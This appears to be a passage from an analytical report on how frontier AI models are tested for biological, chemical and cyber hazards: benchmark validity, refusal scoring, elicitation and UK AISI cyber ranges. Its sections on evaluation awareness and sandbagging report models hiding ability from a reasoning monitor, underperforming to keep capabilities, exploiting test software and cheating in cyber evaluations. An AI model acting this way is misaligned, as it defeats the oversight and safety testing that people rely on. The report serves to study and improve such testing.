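When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. If 5% of the official answers on a 322-question test were wrong, about 16 questions would count against the most capable models, nearly as many as separated the two models in the example above. This matters more in hazard testing than in most fields, because making a capable model look less capable raises the chance of a false negative.

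Hard questions make such errors more likely and harder to find. Ho and Berg say that some VCT questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of expert consensus. The expert average of 22.1% could therefore mean that the questions are hard, that the answer keys are unreliable, or both. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic called VCT saturated, meaning that it could no longer measure improvement, because a model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, which would be near the ceiling only if around half the questions were unanswerable, and they found that implausible. The later score of 52.0% supports their view.

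Results for individual questions also help locate wrong answer keys. If strong models miss a question that weak models answer "correctly", someone should check the key.

### Contamination and training to the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers are in a model's training data or in what it can look up, and it usually raises scores. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test unaided and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the questions. It will score 55% (0.9 × 50% + 10%) instead of 50%, and that 5-point increase is about as large as the sampling margin on VCT.

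Developers often cannot tell whether this has happened. OpenAI built MedChemBench, a benign test of medicinal chemistry with 99 problems, from 117 published papers and patents. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that the company cannot rule out prior exposure of its models to those sources. GPT-6 Astra received only about half the credit for predicting measured values, which suggests that it had not memorised the papers wholesale. The tool-rebuilding study by Muthupandiyan and colleagues measured recall with an automated judge, which found signs of it far more often with a public tool than with a closed one.

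Contamination may matter less than it seems on a pure knowledge test, because a model that has memorised a hazardous fact knows it. It matters more on VCT or DualChem, where the score is meant to predict how well a model would handle a new problem.

A low score can also be misleading, though this problem gets less attention. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They also meant the benchmark to guide unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model, and researchers still use it that way. But if a developer adjusts the removal until the score falls, the model may have lost little beyond what the questions cover. Li and colleagues report that neither probes of the model's internal workings nor adversarial prompts recovered the removed knowledge. Even so, a developer who tunes a model on one set of questions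 should check it on another.

### Saturation

Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests related to biorisk had rapidly saturated. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above the experts and close to full marks. Ho and Berg counted WMDP among the largely saturated tests.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows why easy questions stop being useful. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty b, a discrimination a (how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones) and a guessing floor c:

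P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

For example, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 might answer four-option questions with discrimination a = 1.5 and guessing rate c = 0.25. On an easy question, with difficulty b = 0, they would have a 99.2% and a 99.8% chance of answering correctly. On a hard one, with b = 3.5, the chances would be 49% and 76%. A tester would need more than 900 easy questions, but only about two dozen hard ones, for the expected gap between the models' scores to exceed its 95% margin of error.

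Developers who report only an overall average can therefore miss progress, because old questions that models already solve dilute gains on harder ones. If a model already solves the easy 80% of a benchmark, and its success on the hard 20% rises from one in five to three in five, its total score rises only from 84% to 92%. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to such benchmarks and concluded that many tasks no longer provide information, but that a set of hard tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers have theoretical reasons to connect with real-world risk.

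The method is less reliable when few models have taken a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if nearly every model passes or fails a question, the estimate of its difficulty tends towards infinity, and that this is more likely with small samples. ABC-Bench has a very small sample of eight models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines how models reached their correct answers on saturated questions and tests whether this predicts their ability on questions that are still hard.

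### Formats unlike real work

ProtocolQA, part of a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, shows how an artificial format can mislead. It tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that the inserted errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A high score may therefore reflect a skill that few attackers need.

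Benchmarks can also underrate a model. Liu and colleagues tested whether success on their simulated robot task carried over to a real laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot. The model wrote the code, and a human assistant ran it and returned any error messages until the code worked. All three attempts produced DNA with the expected sequence, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. Liu and colleagues think the simulated test underrated the model because it did not always check its own work. This mattered much less when a person passed back error messages, which an attacker could also do.

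Three successes with a standard kit count against the assumption that performance is always worse in the laboratory than on benchmarks, but they don't show that a model could guide a longer or less familiar procedure.

### Harmless stand-ins

Every public hazard benchmark relies on the assumption that performance on safe material predicts performance on dangerous material. SecureBio's VCT and two tests it modelled on VCT allow a partial check. One of the two covers standard molecular biology methods, and the other covers work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the molecular biology test, 52.0% on VCT and 64.7% on the pathogen test.

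The questions may differ in difficulty, so the raw scores do not show that the model knows more about the dangerous pathogens. The model outperformed every participating expert on all three tests. In this case, the safer tests correctly indicated that it would outperform the experts on the more hazardous one, but nobody could have used them to predict its score.

Refusals are another reason for caution in interpreting scores. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the molecular biology questions and over 90% of the pathogen questions. On ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, so the test of the most hazardous task gives no information about their capability. Refusal benchmarks such as *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measure willingness to answer separately from capability.

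### Scores that mostly track general ability

A new model might score higher on a virology benchmark because it knows more virology, or because it reasons better about everything. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined the construct validity of 56 capability and safety benchmarks by ranking 53 models on each and comparing the rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, their rankings should agree with one another more than with those from knowledge tests.

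A shared label often did not predict whether benchmarks would rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as closely as those with the same label. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their makers meant different things by it.

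A high hazard score that only reflects general ability can still be a valid warning, since a more capable model may well be more dangerous. But such a score may hardly change when a developer removes virology papers from the training data, or when someone retrains an open-weight model on virology. Only a test that measures virology specifically will detect those changes.

Li and colleagues found that their unlearning method sharply reduced WMDP scores and mostly preserved scores on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. WMDP must therefore measure something that can change separately from general ability, which is hard to establish by comparing the scores of ordinary models.

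### Do company tests measure the real risk?

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biorisk tests. Anthropic had prompted the review by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any.

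The private tests were difficult to interpret. In one of Anthropic's tests, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether scores above 100% were possible, because Anthropic had not published the scale's range. They accept that companies must keep some details secret, but this one seems unlikely to help an attacker.

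Ho and Berg's broader criticism is that the tests missed the physical obstacles that sceptics consider decisive. An attacker needs laboratory skills, some of which come only from practice, and a well-equipped laboratory that nobody notices. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. This seems right, since such tests are better at ruling out a danger than at proving it.

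Later work answers part of the criticism. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory check, a robot did the pipetting, so manual skill mattered less than sceptics might expect, although the experimenters supplied the laboratory, the kit and the robot. The benchmarks don't show whether novices actually do better with a model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) began their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, because rising biology scores had not settled that question.

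A developer would also like to know how well a cheap public benchmark predicts the result of a closed expert test. Finding out would require both results for many models. Little of this data is public because, as Ho and Berg observe, one company's model is rarely evaluated on another company's private test. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 includes both kinds of result. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions and found the models' scientific reasoning as impressive as the benchmark scores would suggest, although refusals limited what they could learn about virology. But a single assessment cannot establish a correlation. Even with ten models and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 0.9.

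### What to publish

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers find errors in its answer key, but it also risks contamination and misuse. Li and colleagues published all of WMDP after removing the sensitive material, accepting milder questions in return for openness. Scale instead kept the DualChem data private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own. Scale sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but contamination is a real problem.

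Liu and colleagues published the full ABC-Bench instructions for Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot but withheld those for Screening Evasion. They had worded the withheld prompt to conceal its harmful purpose, so publishing it would have described the task and shown readers how to request it without revealing that purpose. Liu and colleagues also report that published research does not describe how to do this task, which is a further reason for caution.

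Because the prompt for Screening Evasion is withheld, outsiders can read the scores but cannot judge whether the wording was fair or whether a better prompt would have raised them. Withholding it does not remove every hazard either, since the published refusal rates still show which models will attempt the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publication could draw attention to dangerous abilities, but judge that the benefits of testing outweigh this risk.

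Publishing whether each model got each question right or wrong, without the question text, would reduce the drawbacks of keeping the questions secret. Outsiders could then compare models question by question and spot saturated questions and answer keys that may be wrong. But someone still has to read a question to judge whether it is relevant to an attack, so independent reviewers would need confidential access to the most dangerous ones.

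## Getting a model to show all it can do

A model may do badly on a hazard test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on a model's ability. Success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might succeed under other conditions. OpenAI's safety report for its flagship model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes the same caveat.

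Barnett and Thiergart also argue that no behavioural test can set an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers may not need an upper bound to assess misuse, as long as they get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that current tests achieve it. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. A low score can therefore be good evidence about what a lone beginner could do with the model but poor evidence about what a government programme could do.

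### What testers can vary

The best wording for instructions differs between models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another close to guessing. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised results by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The format of a question can matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge CBRN and cyber risks, but its evidence comes from tests in other areas.

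Tools can make a much larger difference. Barnett and Thiergart cite what they consider a striking case from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of flaw in CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Newer models may depend less on special software because developers increasingly train them to use tools, but Barnett and Thiergart consider this very uncertain.

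Measurements of how computing budget affects results are harder to find. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The test was too easy to show what more computing would add, and OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from training. A tight budget may also explain why no agent clearly rebuilt the most complex protein tool in the study by Muthupandiyan and colleagues. SecureBio found that two pre-release versions of Astra could produce workable protein designs within the limits of its design task, so the earlier failures are weak evidence of what the next model can do.

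Further training can bring out abilities that better instructions do not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) worked with models that a team had trained to underperform. Training on a single correct answer from the same test reliably restored the models' scores. Changing the instructions did not do so reliably, and training on other tests did not work. Training on one correct answer also sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models, so a model may have more ability than its first score suggests even if it was not trained to underperform.

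Testers can also use a version of the model without trained refusals, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". This version doesn't always score higher. OpenAI compared the two versions of Astra on three new biological prediction tasks. The helpful-only version did better on two (0.45 against 0.42 on one, and a lower error on the other, 12.58 against 13.13) and worse on the third (0.35 against 0.40). Neither version crossed OpenAI's threshold on any task. It makes sense to test both and use the better result, as OpenAI did.

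Access to such a version gives testers an advantage over most attackers, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that the advantage disappears if someone steals the model or its developer releases it openly.

### One success in several attempts

Suppose a model completes an attack in 3 of 10 runs, a rate that testers have seen on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

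P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%. A developer could truthfully report any of these three figures.

The 83% is the right figure for a cyber attacker who can run the model again cheaply, see at once whether an attempt worked, and carry on after a failure. The 30% is more accurate if the first failure alerts the defenders. It is also more accurate for a beginner in a laboratory, where each attempt may use up scarce materials and several weeks, and the beginner may be unable to tell good advice from bad. The 0.2% matters only for a threshold based on whether a model helps "reliably", as Amazon's is.

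The formula overstates the danger if runs fail for the same reason. If the model can always break into three kinds of network and never into seven others, five attempts on one randomly chosen network still have a 30% chance of success.

Ten runs are also a small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be from 29% to over 99%. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, which would give it about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence, testers would need 59 failures in a row.

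### Scoring refusals

A test that scores refusals as zero measures how often a model refuses as well as what it can do. Zhang and colleagues used this scoring when they compared four models with novices on a long virology task. It suits a test of how models behave under safeguards, but not a test of capability. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused over 90% of SecureBio's pathogen questions, so under this rule it could not have scored above 10% on them, however much it knew.

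Testers can instead leave out refused questions, as SecureBio does, or count them as correct, as OpenAI does to get a cautious upper estimate. The table applies all three rules to OpenAI's tests of Astra's laboratory knowledge. The middle column is calculated from the two figures OpenAI published, assuming that refused questions earned no credit in the first.

| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
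|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, free answers | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Scoring refusals as zero changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, where it would have made a dangerous result look safe. That test covers things that people usually learn by doing the work. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to another 16.

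Leaving refusals out of the score assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but those questions are probably more hazardous and may be harder. Counting refusals as correct can make a model look more capable just because its developer trained it to refuse more often. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores to this effect.

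The two extreme rules are most useful together. If a model crosses the threshold even when refusals count as wrong, as Astra did on two of the tests, the concern does not depend on how refusals are scored. If it stays below the threshold even when refusals count as right, as on ProtocolQA, refusals cannot explain the low score. If the threshold lies between the two scores, the developer needs to test a version of the model that does not refuse.

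### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens a test's validity if the model behaves differently than it would with real users. This can lower scores if the model holds back, or raise them if it exploits the test. OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had worked out, from a label left in the test software, that each set of five candidate proteins contained exactly one correct answer. OpenAI has since retired that test.

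One way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each closed-source developer scored highest in its family.

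These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model tended to judge conversations with Claude to be real use, and which model had written a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Asking the question may also lead the model to suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while working on the original task.

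Developers more often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The rate of such remarks varies a great deal with the conditions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tool responses, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

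Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can understate its awareness, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic describes awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model improved on its predecessor in Anthropic's measure of written awareness, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A falling rate of such remarks may therefore mean only that the model mentions its awareness less often.

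It is also unclear how much awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which written awareness had little effect on what models did. Anthropic likewise saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. But most of this research concerns behaviour, such as deception or rule-breaking, rather than capability. A multiple-choice question about virology is obviously a test, and making it more realistic won't hide that. Awareness matters for a capability score mainly if it leads the model to underperform.

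Testers respond by making tests more realistic and by checking whether results change when models show no awareness of being tested. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. That supports the comparison, though the models may have been aware in the remaining tasks without writing it down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, because awareness was high and Apollo had only three days.

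### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, in tests where sandbagging served a long-term goal. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5. The two results concern different models and settings, and neither shows how often models sandbag on dangerous-capability tests.

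A finding that a model is not sandbagging is only as reliable as the method used to detect it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on the WMDP hazard questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had held back, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability on request, but gives no reason to think that it does so unprompted.

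One proposed check, taken from clinical psychology, is to look for multiple-choice scores far below the guessing rate, since such a score suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform did not show this pattern and instead favoured certain answer positions. The check would not have caught Astra either, since 68.9% is far above chance.

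Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blinded exercise to test whether underperformance could be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The organisers could restore these two models' full performance, which proved that they still had the ability. The other team had to identify which models underperformed. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three ordinary models. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly.

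The first team deliberately made the exercise hard by also giving the ordinary models odd habits to mislead the investigators. The exercise involved one team of investigators and variants of a single base model, so it cannot provide an error rate for real tests. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than proving it exists, and they recommend that developers briefly train a model on correct answers to the test before trusting its score.

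That remedy requires correct answers to train on. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers cannot train a model to show an ability for which no human can supply examples, such as finding a new kind of software flaw. The same difficulty applies to the higher CBRN thresholds, which concern new weapons. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that deliberately underperform without such training.

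### What a low score needs beside it

Testers often publish too little to show how hard they tried to get a model's best performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's report on Astra does not always explain its tests properly and omits the number of questions in one internal test of false statements. They also said that companies commonly rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score for marketing. A developer that does this for its mathematics results should put at least as much effort into its hazard tests, even though a higher score on those is unwelcome.

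For a low score to count as evidence that a model lacks an ability, the report needs to state:

- which version the testers used, whether it had trained refusals, and how it differs from the version for release;
- the instructions, question format and tools, and how the testers chose them;
- the number of attempts at each task, with the success rate for one attempt and for several;
- the time and computing budget, and whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped;
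- any further training, and what data the testers used for it;
- the number of refusals, and the score when they count as wrong and when they count as right;
- how the testers looked for evaluation awareness and underperformance, what they found, and how often their method catches known cases.

The report also needs to specify which attacker this effort was meant to match. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin to allow for uncertain measurements, and these details help a developer decide how wide that margin should be. If the last change of tools raised the score by ten points, a score five points below the threshold is not a reason to clear the model.

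## Testing cyber attack skills in simulated networks

Cyber security testers can let a model attempt a whole attack against a simulated network, called a cyber range, whereas testers in biology and chemistry have to infer the danger of a whole attack from harmless pieces of it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the agency gives an AI agent a goal on a cyber range, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works towards it over many steps without human help.

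Test results are easier to compare with real events for cyber attacks than for other hazards, because companies and governments now regularly report attacks that involved AI, including some in 2026 that came from the tests themselves.

### What a range adds to isolated puzzles

Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach hidden text. In a range, which is a simulated network, the model must also find out what is on the network, choose where to go next, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. SpecterOps (2026), a security company that built ranges for UK AISI, says that its environments require models to reason over the long term and link separate attacks, and that these conditions make AI's limitations measurable.

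Because an attack succeeds only if every step does, long sequences magnify small differences in skill. Over 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at 94% of steps would finish about 14% of attacks, compared with 72% for a model that succeeds at 99% of steps and 97% for one that succeeds at 99.9%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how two models with similar puzzle scores can differ greatly in a simulated network.

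Test results fit this pattern. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI and human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the human teams, but the human teams did far better on the final multi-step ones. The security company Irregular later tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, on isolated tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on network attacks of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, the averages were 100% for Astra and 85% for Sol. On UK AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

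A single run on a range can take more than a day, so testers get few results. If they count only complete attacks, a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first, and the score may jump from zero to near 100% between one model and the next. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning. Testers also need to read what the agent did, because an agent that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test has not shown that it could complete the intended attack. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

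### The Last Ones

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which the designers planted a weakness. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the doubling reflects rapid progress. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Stronger evidence of rapid progress is that any model finished at all, since no publicly released model had done so before April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the agency's multi-step simulations.

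A simulated network with a planted weakness has a known solution, so testers can be sure that a failure reflects the agent and not an impossible task. But a success shows only that the agent can find a route that testers prepared. Many real networks have similar weaknesses, though a company that has fixed the obvious ones would learn little from the result.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack path.

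The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The agents had to obtain a credential for the research network's main administrator account, and the testers told them only that objective. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

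GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker with $2,000 and the same unrestricted model could afford nearly 12 attempts.

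Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this network, because every run attacked the same target. To estimate what share of other hardened networks the model would defeat, testers would need to run it on many different networks, even if only once or twice on each.

UK AISI says the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes it less likely that the models merely recognised a familiar exercise, and makes the range a better guide to how they would perform on networks with undiscovered weaknesses.

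### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

UK AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

Automated software protected individual machines on the network, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. Fifteen hours might give an alert team time to intervene. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks that such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Irregular's tests suggest that the lack of a security team is important. On tasks that involved evading detection, a skill that Zero Energy did not test, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

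A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they had no login credentials. UK AISI says the agents in effect began from a position of "assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. The error probably matters less for comparing the models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage. UK AISI plans to test the next version from starting points both outside and inside the network.

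The agents only had to obtain an administrator's credential. This can open the way to serious harm, but an attacker who wanted to find valuable research, copy it out of the network unnoticed or disrupt the company's work would have more steps to complete.

Other conditions made the task easier. A Windows feature that protects login credentials was off because it didn't work well with the simulation software, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services. It also had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in a working company. That last difference could make the range harder to attack than a real network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that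 the NCSC notes the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

UK AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might all improve performance, and the agency did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the result is a floor only under the test's conditions. A competent security team defending the network could lower the success rate, and these runs don't show by how much.

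Haigh's interpretation seems about right. He says the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

Results for "hardened" systems may not be comparable across tests. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, but the same model later defeated a hardened network in UK AISI's testing. The two organisations may have used different defences, starting positions or time limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also uses the word in its definition of the Critical level, which the company assigned to GPT-6 Astra. Readers need a list of defences, such as the one UK AISI gives, to tell whether two tests of "hardened" systems agree.

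### Estimating the trend

UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Researchers usually measure length by the time a human expert would need. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

L(t) = L(0) × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

In May 2026 the agency reported that task length in its narrow set of cyber tests was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. Small changes in the doubling time have large effects on a forecast. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

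UK AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the agency had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after the first model completed The Last Ones.

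The measured trend may depend partly on how much computing power testers let agents use. UK AISI reports that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, a low limit will hide some of their advantage. A forecast based on old tests with low limits could then be too low even if the underlying trend had not changed.

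UK AISI also found in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh, assuming a gap of four to six months, expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. The forecast depends on the gap staying short and on open-weight developers continuing to release their best models.

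### How well tests matched events

The table lists test results alongside reported attacks and defensive uses. Most of the accounts of attacks come from The Jakarta Post and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence and argues for more spending on it.

| Period | Tests | Reported events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI teams match humans on easy puzzles but trail far behind on multi-step ones | |
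| August 2025 | AI systems find 54 of 70 planted flaws in a US government contest | |
| Autumn 2025 | No public model has completed The Last Ones | Anthropic reports a large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | OpenAI expands a programme that gives vetted defenders a cyber model |
| July and August 2026 | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test; suspected Chinese actors reportedly use autonomous AI against government bodies in an Asian country |
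| By early December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra complete Zero Energy | Reports of AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department |

The trend in test results matches the trend in reported attacks. Over these two years, models progressed from solving puzzles to carrying out complete simulated attacks, and reports of real attacks with little human involvement appeared in the same period.

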